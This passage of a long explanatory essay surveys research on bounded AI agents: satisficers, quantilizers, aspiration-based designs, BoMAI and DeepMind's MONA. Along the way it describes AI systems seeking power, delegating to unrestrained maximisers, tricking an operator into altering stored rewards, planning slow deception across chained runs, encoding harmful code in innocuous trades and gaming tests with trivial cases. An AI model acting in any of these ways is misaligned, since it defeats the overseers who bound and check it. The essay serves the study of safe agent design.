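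Readers also suggested giving the agent many targets at once. Armstrong showed that this reduces to a single target, which requires the expected value of the smallest result to be above zero after each target is subtracted from its own score. The reader who had raised the idea accepted this, but still thought that an agent that must do well on hundreds of things people care about would find it harder to devise a plan that wrecks everything else. This helps because the score then covers more of what matters, which would also have helped Mickey.

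### Reflective stability

Armstrong's argument concerns what an agent would accept as its replacement. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can rewrite itself or build a successor, it will build only a successor that thinks the same way in that respect. A paperclip maximiser is normally stable in its goal, because a successor with another goal would make fewer paperclips.

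A satisficer passes only a weaker test, which Yudkowsky calls reflective consistency. It will approve of another satisficer as its successor, so it does not reject its own way of thinking. But it may also approve of a maximiser if it expects the maximiser to reach the target.

A satisficer that is merely indifferent to becoming a maximiser may still be likely to become one over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of producing a maximiser, and a maximiser has no reason to change back, the chance that the agent is still a satisficer is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 rewrites and below 1% after 500. The 1% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the chance is the same every time. A satisficer that never rewrites itself or builds other agents would not face this risk.

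Yudkowsky wants the effort of any agent the AI builds to count as the AI's own. The AI would then break its limit if it built a second AI that optimises without restraint, even if building it took little work, but it might be allowed to build one as restrained as itself. He considers stability the main unsolved part of the problem and sees some progress in the quantilizer, which limits how strongly an agent selects among plans.

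### What the retargetability theorems prove

A satisficer may seek power even if it always remains a satisficer. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved results about an agent that picks at random, with equal probability, from all the options scoring at or above a threshold.

Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. In each, the outcomes that score 10 and 5 pass a threshold of 3.

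| Score for death | Number of arrangements | Maximiser's chance of surviving | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 67% | 67% |

The satisficer is at least as likely to survive as to die in every arrangement, and it is certain to survive in two. Averaged over all six arrangements, its chance of surviving is the same as the maximiser's, because neither agent favours any outcome overall and two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to stay alive.

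The general result concerns "retargetable" agents, whose choices someone can redirect by changing a setting such as the scores. Let A be the options open to an agent without extra power, and B the options that require it. Suppose B contains n copies of A, in the sense that swapping the labels on outcomes turns A into each copy. Then, among all the rearrangements of any set of scores, those that make the agent more likely to choose from B outnumber those that make it more likely to choose from A by at least n to one. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for satisficers and for every other rule that depends only on expected scores, including one that always picks the worst option.

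Suppose an agent can reach one outcome without gaining power and 99 more by gaining it. Averaged over all arrangements of utilities across the outcomes, a satisficer with at least one outcome that meets its threshold has a 99% chance of choosing one that requires power, the same as a maximiser.

The theorems make several assumptions that limit what they say about a real instruction.

- The agent chooses among outcomes and can bring about the one it picks. A Pac-Man who pressed buttons at random would soon die, whereas one who picked a final outcome at random would usually have to survive for a while to reach it.
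- The results for satisficers cover a finite set of options, and the swaps that turn A into its copies must leave the full set of options unchanged.
- Every arrangement of the scores counts equally. A company that wants 1,000 sensors does not choose its scores by shuffling them, and it would never give a ruined supplier the score it meant for a delivery.
- The satisficer picks at random among the options that pass. If it breaks ties by something outside the score, such as how closely a plan follows ordinary business practice, the general result about expected scores no longer covers it.

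Turner and Tadepalli write that their results do not prove that anyone will build AI that seeks power over the world. They also expect retargetability to increase as training methods improve, because developers can easily redirect the results of a method that can train an agent for many different tasks.

Thorstad objects to the counting itself. He discusses an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues about agents that choose optimally, and expects many of his objections to apply to its successors. He argues that an agent acts on the scores it has, so its behaviour under shuffled scores is weak evidence of what it will do. At most, the shuffled scores might describe other agents that the same developers could easily have built, and someone would have to show that those agents are close alternatives.

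Thorstad also uses the theorem to challenge the conclusion people draw from it. In the original model, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so it offers few options. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of the scores favour going there. Either designers can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat Dreamland as much the same as being switched off. In the latter case, one can infer little from the number of states about whether the agent would avoid shutdown.

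In the same way, splitting Pac-Man's death into 98 endings, each with a different sheep to count, lowers the satisficer's average chance of surviving from 67% to 2%. The theorem is still correct, but its practical meaning depends on which outcomes the agent scores separately. Against bounded rewrites, it supports only the narrower claim that lowering the standard from "best" to "good enough" does not itself steer an agent away from power. Any such steering has to come from the scores or from how the agent picks among acceptable plans.

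### Whether an AI can stay lazy

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in 2025, in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* considers the suggestion that developers build an AI too lazy to take over the world. It gives the example of a very lazy person, who might well take the chance to create a hard-working servant. An AI that does not mind work, but stops when the job is done, might also find it about as easy to build a harder-working mind as to do the job itself. *Can we just make it lazy?*, a shorter answer on the same site, adds that a lazy AI would not mind "curing" its own laziness if there were a lazy way to do it.

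Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that laziness limits effort, not ambition. They ask whether people who say they have no grand plans would wipe out malaria if a reliable genie made it easy. As a mind becomes more capable, it can change more with the same effort, so a fixed dislike of work restrains it less.

The argument so far rests on what laziness means and on comparisons with people. It shows that a lazy AI could build a hard-working one, but not that every lazy AI would, because a lazy AI might also dislike delegating work, or dislike large effects even when they take little effort.

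Yudkowsky and Soares mostly offer predictions, which they label as such, about whether training could produce an AI with such dislikes. They imagine a large international project that trains an AI on practice problems and penalises it for doing too much, trying too hard or persisting too long. They guess that companies would not do this themselves, because hard-working AI is more profitable. They predict that the project would produce only "a surface patch". The AI might talk and act lazily, but its laziness would not last once developers had pushed it far enough to cure cancer. They also doubt that gradient descent, the standard method of training an AI by many small adjustments, would reliably find a form of laziness that survives as the AI reflects on itself, grows and modifies itself.

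Their main argument is that a plan to push the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than a plan to push a little, build nothing that pushes harder, and not try too hard to push by exactly the right amount. They call this a recurring lesson of research on the problem. Armstrong's failed attempt to design a lasting satisficer fits that lesson, but it concerns an idealised agent that someone specifies in advance, so his argument does not establish whether training by gradient descent favours the simpler structure.

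Today's models are weak evidence either way. The models Young described stop at a good enough result, but the prediction is about far more capable systems with much more freedom to modify themselves and build others. A closer test would train a model to stop at "good enough", let it delegate, and examine the instructions it gives its helpers. For example, the model might keep its own spending under a $10,000 cap but give a helper the open-ended objective of finding the lowest possible price.

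## The view that the method of choosing must be bounded too

A threshold rules out unacceptable plans, but the agent still has to choose among the acceptable ones. In the sensor market, an agent that breaks ties by price chooses to lie. Some researchers have therefore tried to bound the method of choosing, so that a high score gives a plan only a limited advantage.

The simplest method is to pick at random among the plans that pass. Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed an agent of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their setting, the agent observes a higher reward than the true one in a few states. For example, a robot's reward reading might be inflated whenever it stands in the shower. A maximiser would go there and stay. Their agent instead explores until it has visited every state, lists the states whose reading reaches a threshold, picks one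 with equal probability and stays in it. If 100 of 10,000 states are faulty, their formula puts the threshold at 0.9, where 1 is the highest reading. Under their assumptions, the agent's average loss gets close to zero when the share of faulty states is small.

This works only if good states greatly outnumber faulty ones above the threshold. It also depends on how the designers count states. If they divided the shower into a thousand separate states, the robot would probably end up in the shower, just as extra endings changed Pac-Man's odds of survival.

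### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, avoided the counting problem by weighting plans unequally. Her design, the quantilizer, relies on a trusted source, a probability distribution over plans. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, suggests weighting each plan by how likely a person is to carry it out. The agent then takes four steps.

1. It lists the plans the trusted source might produce, with the probability of each.
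2. It calculates each plan's expected score and ranks the plans from best to worst.
3. It goes down the ranking until the plans it has passed have a total probability of q under the trusted source, and discards the rest. If a plan straddles the cut-off, the agent keeps only part of its probability.
4. It picks one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to the probabilities it kept.

When q is 1, the agent imitates the trusted source. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser, but only over plans the source could produce.

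The remaining probabilities add up to q, so the agent divides each by q to make them add up to 1. Let γ(a) be the chance that the trusted source produces plan a, and Q(a) the chance that the quantilizer picks it. Then, for every plan,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

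Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted source's, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful.

Suppose q is 0.01 and the trusted source has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a plan that ruins the supplier. The quantilizer then picks such a plan with a probability of at most 10⁻⁴. But the same limit applies to good plans. If the source has a 10⁻⁹ chance of producing a brilliant plan, the quantilizer picks it with a probability of at most 10⁻⁷, however brilliant it is. Lowering q to 10⁻⁶ raises that limit to only 10⁻³, and at that setting the quantilizer could pick a ruinous plan every time without violating the guarantee.

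### Setting q for the sensor purchase

Suppose the company uses its records of past sensor purchases as the trusted source. In 0.2% of them, the buyer lied to the supplier and paid $7,900. Honest buyers paid prices spread evenly between $8,200 and $9,800. Each lie later cost the company $5,000 in legal fees and lost goodwill, a cost that the agent's score leaves out. All the purchases were equally likely to succeed, so the agent ranks them by price.

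| q | Chance of lying | Average price | Average price plus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | $8,998 | $9,008 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | $8,596 | $8,616 |
| 0.1 | 2% | $8,271 | $8,371 |
| 0.01 | 20% | $8,145 | $9,145 |
| 0.002 | 100% | $7,900 | $12,900 |

Of these settings, 0.1 is the best for the company. With a smaller q, the price keeps falling while the real cost rises. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that adjusting this setting seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The company can't know the last column in advance, because if it knew the hidden cost, it could include it in the score.

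Nobody in the records ever bought up the market, so the quantilizer cannot choose plan D at any setting.

In *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor treats the score as an estimate of what people want that is accurate on average over the plans the trusted source produces. An estimate that is $1 too high on average might be right about almost every plan and $1 million too high for a single one-in-a-million plan. A maximiser may well choose that plan. With q at 0.01, a quantilizer loses at most $100 on average to such errors. If the guaranteed result is worse than doing nothing, Taylor's agent does nothing.

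### Which harms the guarantee covers

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same 1/q guarantee has a higher expected score. The guarantee has to hold for every possible harm, including one that only plan a causes, so a method can pick plan a with a probability of at most γ(a)/q. The same limit applies to every other plan, so the best a method can do is pick the top-ranked plans as often as the limit allows and never pick the others, which is what a quantilizer does.

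The proof assumes that any plan might be harmful, to any degree. Designers who know more about which plans are harmful can do better. If the company knew that only lies caused hidden harm, and could recognise them, it could rule them out and let the agent take the cheapest honest offer. That would cost $8,200, which is $171 less than the best result in the table.

The guarantee also covers only harms, with no hidden benefits to offset them. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divided an agent's true performance into the score its designers wrote down and a hidden part they left out. Carey assumed the hidden part lowers performance by at most a known amount on average when people do the task, and asked which method guarantees the best result.

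| Hidden part of performance | Method with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has an upper limit but can be arbitrarily bad | Quantilizing |
| Has a lower limit but can be arbitrarily good | Maximising or exact imitation, depending on the numbers |
| Has no limit in either direction | Exact imitation |

To see why hidden benefits matter, suppose half of all ordinary plans do $1 million of unnoticed good and the other half do $1 million of unnoticed harm. Plans drawn from the trusted source then do no harm on average. But if the harmful plans are cheaper, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 keeps only the harmful ones. Taylor recognised this weakness and suggested that ordinary actions might really be like this, because small acts can have large effects much later.

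### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on altered versions of three standard simulated tasks. In each, the agent's score differed from what Carey wanted it to do.

| Task | What the score rewarded | What Carey wanted | What a maximiser did | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
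| Hopper, a simulated robot | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there | 380 |

To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked the human demonstrations by the agent's score and trained neural networks to imitate only the top half, quarter, tenth or hundredth. Carey trained each quantilizer five times. For comparison, Carey also trained one network to imitate all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent to maximise the score.

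The quantilizers did better than the maximisers at the real task in all three cases, but they did not always beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer trained on the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat imitation, while those with a larger q were not much better than it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Copying people was therefore enough to prevent most of the cheating.

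The results also did not match the theory well. Video Pinball was the only task in which Carey's theorems gave quantilizers a guarantee, but quantilizers did best in Hopper. Carey notes that the networks learned from a sample of the trusted source and only approximated a true quantilizer. Small samples may have hurt the pinball results in particular, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games.

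### Where the trusted source comes from

*Embedded Agency* asks how designers are supposed to choose the trusted source and q. Records of human behaviour are a reasonable source for buying sensors, but they are much less useful for a problem nobody has solved. If the source gives a working cure for cancer a probability of zero, the quantilizer will never find one, because zero divided by q is still zero. If the source includes more unusual plans, the quantilizer can achieve more, but people have the least reason to trust those plans.

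A quantilizer is practical to run only when q is fairly large. With q at 1%, an agent can draw a few hundred plans from the source, score them and choose at random among the best few. With q at one in a million, it would need to score millions of plans. A designer could use a directed search for high-scoring plans instead, but would then need another way to keep the source's probabilities. These difficulties may be why LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, although Carey did build small ones.

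The trusted source also determines whether a quantilizer will hand its work to a maximiser, as a plain satisficer may. MIRI points out that the quantilizer will rarely do this if such delegation is very unlikely under the source. If the source gives it a probability of one in a million and q is 0.01, the quantilizer will delegate with a probability of at most one in 10,000. But people now routinely give jobs to AI agents. If 1% of the plans in the source involve telling another agent to find the lowest possible price, and those plans score best, the same quantilizer will delegate every time. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents.

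### Measuring the limit in bits

One critic argued that a quantilizer is about as capable as a maximiser that may use only log₂(1/q) bits to describe its choice. If we draw 1/q plans from the trusted source and number them, there is about a 63% chance that at least one belongs to the top fraction q, and drawing a few times as many makes this nearly certain. A maximiser that can only name a number from the list can therefore do about as well as the quantilizer. Naming a number takes 6.6 bits when q is 0.01, roughly one typed character, and about 20 bits when q is one in a million.

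The critic considered quantilizers a failure for this reason, since people at MIRI had already decided that restricting an AI's inputs and outputs would not make it safe. But the danger of 20 bits depends on what they select from. They can pick out any one of a million computer programs, and some short programs could be very dangerous. If they select from a million ordinary sensor purchases, the worst result is the worst of those purchases. The critic's full argument assumes that the available plans include writing and running any short program, but plans drawn from purchasing records would not include that.

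### Many ordinary steps

An agent can also build a highly unusual plan from ordinary steps. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses each of ten steps separately, it makes no single step more than ten times as likely as it is under the trusted source, but it could make a particular sequence of ten steps 10¹⁰ times as likely.

In Taylor's example, the agent makes two choices, each time naming a number between 0 and 1 and scoring that amount. The trusted source picks every number with equal probability. Harm occurs only if both numbers are above 0.875, which happens 1 time in 64 when the source picks. If the agent quantilizes the pair together with q at 0.125, it causes harm 1 time in 8, which is within the guarantee. If it quantilizes each choice separately with the same q, it causes harm every time, because both numbers are always above 0.875.

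In a longer example, an AI buys or sells one Google share every minute. The trusted source buys or sells with equal probability. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the result as a program. An AI could use its trades to spell out the code of a dangerous AI without making any single trade more than twice as likely as under the source. Taylor notes that a quantilizer that chose each trade independently would not do this. The example shows that checking each decision separately does not limit the harm from all of them together.

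A designer can restore the guarantee by quantilizing whole plans, but the agent then has much less room to improve on the source. If a plan has 1,000 steps and q is 0.01, an agent that spreads the permitted factor of 100 evenly can make each step no more than 0.5% more likely than the source would. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with the number of steps. As a compromise, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for problems with a finite number of states, whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. It assumes that the harm comes from separate penalties at individual steps. The share trader breaks that assumption unless the agent's model keeps track of what the other computer has recorded.

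### Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer

A quantilizer still treats a higher score as better. Armstrong's *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (April 2017) describes an agent that does not, a doubly bounded satisficer, which aims to keep its expected score between a lower and an upper bound. It will not generally turn itself into a maximiser of that score, because a maximiser might exceed the upper bound.

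Armstrong imagines an agent that sees two random numbers between 0 and 1, picks one and receives it as its score. Picking at random gives an expected score of 1/2, and always picking the larger number gives 2/3. An agent whose bounds are just below and just above 1/2 can therefore pick at random. If the bounds are just below and just above 2/3, it has to behave almost exactly like a maximiser.

Other targets allow odder behaviour. The agent might pick the larger number when both are above 1/2 and otherwise pick at random. Both numbers are above 1/2 a quarter of the time, and the larger then averages 5/6. Half the time, one number is above 1/2 and the other below, and a random pick averages 1/2. In the remaining quarter, both are below and the average is 1/4. The expected score is

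¼ × 5/6 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 25/48.

Armstrong's post gives 19/48, an arithmetic slip that does not affect his point. He argues that this behaviour does not maximise any natural score, so the agent is not a hidden maximiser.

The upper bound still allows some kinds of maximiser. An agent that faces no uncertainty can turn itself into a maximiser of a new score, which is 1 when the result falls between the bounds and 0 otherwise. If that maximiser later became unsure of the result, it would have the same reason as the broom with the cauldron to keep checking.

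The agent may also avoid information. Suppose the bounds on its expected score lie around 1/2, but it always takes the larger number when it can see both. Looking at the numbers would raise its expected score to 2/3, above the upper bound, so not looking serves its objective better.

Armstrong says the design is not directly useful. The user must supply both bounds and give up any result above the upper one, and the agent still has no rule for choosing among the plans that fit within them.

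### Passing a target from step to step

SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, adds such a rule. Its agents pursue aspirations. For example, an AI that manages the climate might aim to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP.

An agent can easily meet a target for an expected value in a dangerous way. If told to restore the pre-industrial temperature, it could toss a weighted coin to choose between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming, with the odds set so that the average temperature matched the target. The project's algorithm tries to avoid this by choosing intermediate actions.

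*Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* illustrates it with a household robot sent to buy apples. The robot can walk to the market, take a bus that has a 2/3 chance of arriving before closing time, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. The household wants 2.5 apples on average.

Before it sets out, the robot works backwards from the end of the trip to find the lowest and highest expected number of apples for each action. It then gives each action its own target, which is 2.5 if the action can achieve it and otherwise the nearest number the action can achieve.

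| Action | Lowest expected number | Highest expected number | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Next, the robot selects one action whose target is at most 2.5 and one whose target is at least 2.5, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average 2.5. If the two actions are staying at home and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys three apples, for an average of 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

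If the robot selects staying at home and the bus, it always takes the bus, because the bus has a target of exactly 2.5, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If it reaches the market, it sets its new target a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75, so it buys three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. If the bus is late, it gets none. The overall average is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

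The rescaling works because the bus's lowest and highest values are averages over arriving and not arriving, so the points a quarter of the way up each later range average out to a point a quarter of the way up the bus's range. The project uses this to prove that the agent meets its target exactly if its model of the world is correct and the target is achievable.

The household can accept an average because it shops every week and keeps spare apples, so good and bad trips cancel out. A company that needs 1,000 sensors once would not want an even chance of getting 2,000 or none.

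The algorithm still allows some extreme behaviour. When an action cannot achieve the current target, the agent assigns it the nearest achievable value, which is either the highest or the lowest in that action's range. If the agent then takes the action, it must act as a maximiser or minimiser from that point on. This is harmless when it means buying three apples. Where it would be dangerous, designers can replace the highest and lowest values with those of two more moderate strategies.

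### The cost of planning this way

The agent needs a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the probability of every result. It also has to calculate what a maximiser would achieve, even though it does not intend to act like one.

Dima and colleagues extend the method to several quantities at once in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. For d quantities, the agent compares its options with d + 1 reference strategies. The preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. Preparation is fast for a shopping trip, but a task described by 20 independent yes-or-no facts has about a million states. In random test environments, the number of attempts needed to find suitable reference strategies seemed to grow only in proportion to d, but Dima and colleagues have not proved this.

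A user could specify several quantities at once, for example by asking for ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each. This limits only average spending, so it is looser than an ordinary spending cap. An agent with an average limit of $10,000 could spend $30,000 a quarter of the time if it spent $3,000 otherwise. A user who wants a firmer limit can set a maximum probability of overspending. The user can also set minimum probabilities for desired events, such as a 95% chance that the sensors arrive.

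### Using the remaining freedom

When several actions fit the target, one way to choose among them is by how predictable their results are. Staying at home or walking gives the robot either zero or three apples, while taking the bus can also give it six, so a robot that prefers less variation would stay at home or walk.

Dima and colleagues also suggest favouring actions close to a default, such as what people usually do, so human behaviour plays a similar role to the one it has in a quantilizer. Another criterion, "disordering potential", measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried or malfunctioned. In a world without chance, an action that leaves the agent able to bring about 1,024 different futures scores 10 bits, while one that leaves it only eight possible futures scores 3 bits. An agent that prefers low scores will tend to avoid gaining so much influence over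 the future.

They advise against minimising any of these measures outright, for the same reason that Yudkowsky worries about an AI that minimises its impact. Instead, the agent combines the measures into a penalty and chooses randomly among acceptable actions, favouring those with lower penalties. They argue that a random acceptable action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way, although this depends on harmful actions being rare among the acceptable ones.

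### Whether the agent still maximises something

Some critics assume that an agent with a target must maximise its probability of meeting it, as the broom did. Heitzig replies that the user sets a range for an expected value. A strategy's expected value is either in that range or outside it, so the agent has nothing to maximise. If the broom were told to make the probability of a full cauldron between 95% and 99%, pouring until it was 99.9% sure would break the instruction.

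Heitzig also answers the claim that every agent maximises something. Anyone can invent a score afterwards that gives 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else, but in his view what matters is whether the agent found its action by searching for the maximum of a score.

This resolves the original worry as long as the agent relies on its model. If designers asked the agent to be as sure as possible that its estimate of the expected value was correct, it would go back to checking endlessly. The algorithm includes no such requirement, but its proof covers only agents whose model is already correct.

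The user has to supply the target, and it must leave some slack. If the household asks for six apples, the robot has to walk and buy six, as a maximiser would, which leaves no choice to make using the safety criteria. A low target leaves more freedom but gives up results that might have been easy to get. Heitzig argues that this doesn't make such agents weak, because maximising an imperfect score often produces poor results by the user's real standards.

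The project has so far left out any rule against the system getting other agents to maximise. It also assumes that designers write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from what the system learns, which excludes a single large neural network that learns its own way of choosing. Dima and colleagues report early signs that reinforcement learning can estimate the ranges the method needs when there is only one quantity, but designers would still have to supply the rule that uses those ranges.

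## The view that bounded systems do less and lose to unbounded ones

Some critics accept that bounds make an AI safer but still expect the approach to fail, because people will want work that a bounded system cannot do. titotal suggested dividing a complex task into chunks, each short enough for its own deadline, but Mauricio's objection was about problems that nobody knows how to divide. A user cannot order a cure for cancer in ten parts, as they could a million paperclips, because working out what the parts are is much of the job.

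titotal replied that every application will have at least some constraints that greatly reduce the risk. Mauricio was unsure whether this would hold for systems that carry out long, large plans.

Quantity caps and deadlines exclude different work. Suppose an AI runs a shipyard where each ship takes two years to build. A cap of one ship per run still lets it plan two years ahead, but a one-month deadline prevents it from finishing any ships, even if there is no cap on how many it can build.

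### The requirement to be competitive

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wants safety methods to be competitive, meaning that a safe system should be about as efficient and capable as the best system anyone could build by any means. He points out that a developer can easily avoid unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so the hard part is avoiding it without giving up too much.

His precise test is that the share of resources spent on safety should fall towards zero as systems become more powerful. If safety takes $100,000 of a $1 million project and $100 million of a $1 billion project, the share stays at 10% and the method fails. If it takes only $10 million of the larger project, the share falls to 1%, which is the right direction.

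Christiano gives two reasons for such a demanding standard. First, people can easily tell that a method is uncompetitive but find it very hard to tell by how much, so they may convince themselves that the loss is tolerable. Second, a developer cannot safely adopt a less efficient method alone, because unless everyone coordinates, whoever accepts the most risk will build the most efficient systems. He expects society to accept some loss of efficiency for safety, but a larger loss makes an agreement harder to reach and enforce.

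The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* defines the term as the extra cost of making an AI aligned. It credits Christiano with distinguishing two responses, getting people to pay the tax and finding ways to lower it. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates performance, cost and date, so a safe system can lose by doing the job worse, being more expensive or arriving later. Rewriting an instruction to make it bounded takes a minute and delays nothing, but it reduces performance, or raises running costs if the user has to run the system many times.

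### Running the system again

titotal's answer to the loss of output was that anyone who wants more can start a new run. How much this costs depends on how much work each run has to repeat. Suppose a factory needs 5 hours of setup for each run and 1 hour for every 1,000 units, and a customer wants 10,000 units.

| Quantity cap per run | Runs | Setup | Production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 hours | 10 hours | 15 hours |
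| 5,000 | 2 | 10 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| 2,000 | 5 | 25 hours | 10 hours | 35 hours |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 hours | 10 hours | 60 hours |

The tightest cap makes the job take four times as long. It also fails Christiano's test, because setup takes five of every six hours however large the order is. A cap of 50,000 units would do much better on very large orders, with 5 hours of setup for every 50 of production. A user who sets the cap a little above the largest order they expect loses nothing.

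The factory could also run ten copies of the system at once. This would finish the order in 6 hours, sooner than the single run, but would still use 60 hours of machine time. Or the first run could leave the machines set up for the next, which brings the total back to 15 hours. Both remedies weaken the separation between runs. Ten copies that can communicate may act as one system with ten times the cap, and a run that can leave machines set up for the next can leave other things for it too.

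### Work that builds on earlier work

Research is harder to restart than a production line. Suppose a project needs 100 experiments in a row, each designed using all the earlier results, and each run has a deadline that allows only ten. If no results carry over between runs, every later run will spend all its time repeating the first ten experiments, and the project will never reach experiment 11, however many runs the user pays for.

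Notes from earlier runs solve this. If reading them takes each new run as long as one experiment, the first run completes ten experiments and each later run completes nine, so the project finishes in 11 runs. The deadline then adds only the time for ten reading sessions.

But the notes also let a plan last longer than any single run. An early run could recommend buying certain equipment, a later one could connect it, and a third could use it for something that no user would have approved at the start. The time limit protected against slow deception because an AI with a month to act could not spend 20 years preparing, but a chain of 240 one-month runs with good notes could.

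Whether the chain would pursue such a plan depends on how the designers score each run. If the score is the success of the whole project, each run is rewarded for helping later ones, and the chain behaves like one long-term agent despite the deadline. If the score covers only the run's own results, a run gains nothing by scheming for its successors, but it also gains nothing by writing them useful notes, so someone has to reward the notes separately. People could read the notes, keep the ones that look helpful and delete the rest. The long-term planning would then be done by people, and the project could advance only as far as they can understand it.

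### BoMAI, a design with sealed episodes

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proved results about BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that maximizes reward only within its current episode. The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give no reward.

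BoMAI maximises only the reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, and it has received all of the episode's reward by the time the operator leaves, so taking over the world would not increase that reward.

A human mentor sometimes chooses BoMAI's actions for an episode, more often when BoMAI expects to learn more from it. Cohen and colleagues' first main result is a proof that BoMAI's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the chance of calling on the mentor falls towards zero. They suspect, but have not proved, that BoMAI would end up far better than any person.

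The second result concerns safety and must address a gap in the simple argument. The rewards are stored in the computer's memory, where someone could change them later. If nobody has ever done so, BoMAI's experience fits two theories equally well. Its reward could be what the operator typed, or it could be whatever the memory ends up containing. An agent that believed the second theory might try to trick the operator into having the memory altered after the door opened.

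To prevent this, the designers make BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take more memory. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI will eventually settle for good on theories that give it no reason to interfere outside, with a probability that approaches 1 as this preference gets stronger.

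Both proofs need strong assumptions. The true theory of the world must be among those BoMAI considers, which means simulating the entire world along with many alternatives, so nobody could run it. The safety proof also assumes that every sufficiently accurate theory of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues support this with a finding that is only loosely related: successful agents on a public set of simulated tasks used more memory in larger environments. The proofs also describe the long run. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that rewards stop when the door opens well before it knew enough to make elaborate plans for the world outside.

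BoMAI also has substantial drawbacks. The operator can reward only what seems right, so BoMAI benefits from being correct only when that makes it more convincing. Cohen and colleagues suggest that after a bad proposal, a better-informed team could ask for the best argument against the next one. People would then carry the lessons from one episode to the next, as in the arrangement with human note-readers. This could work for research that consists of proposals and arguments, but if the research needs a three-year clinical trial, people have to run it themselves. Meanwhile, a rival's unconfined AI could run its own trials, and BoMAI would need to do more than match a human mentor to keep up.

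### MONA, a training method that people can run

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a related idea on real models. Most of today's AI agents learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it. An agent can therefore learn to do something odd at step one because it leads to a reward at step ten, even if nobody understands why it helps.

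*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes this link. Training reinforces each step based only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer approves of.

One of the test environments shows how this changes what the agent learns. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model scores the tests for being valid and correct, and this counts for a tenth as much as passing them. Suppose thorough tests score 0.9, and the code then passes 60% of them, while trivial tests score 0.7 and the code passes them all. (These scores are invented.)

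| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Trivial | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals and so favours trivial tests, whereas MONA favours thorough tests because it compares 0.09 with 0.07 when it trains the first step.

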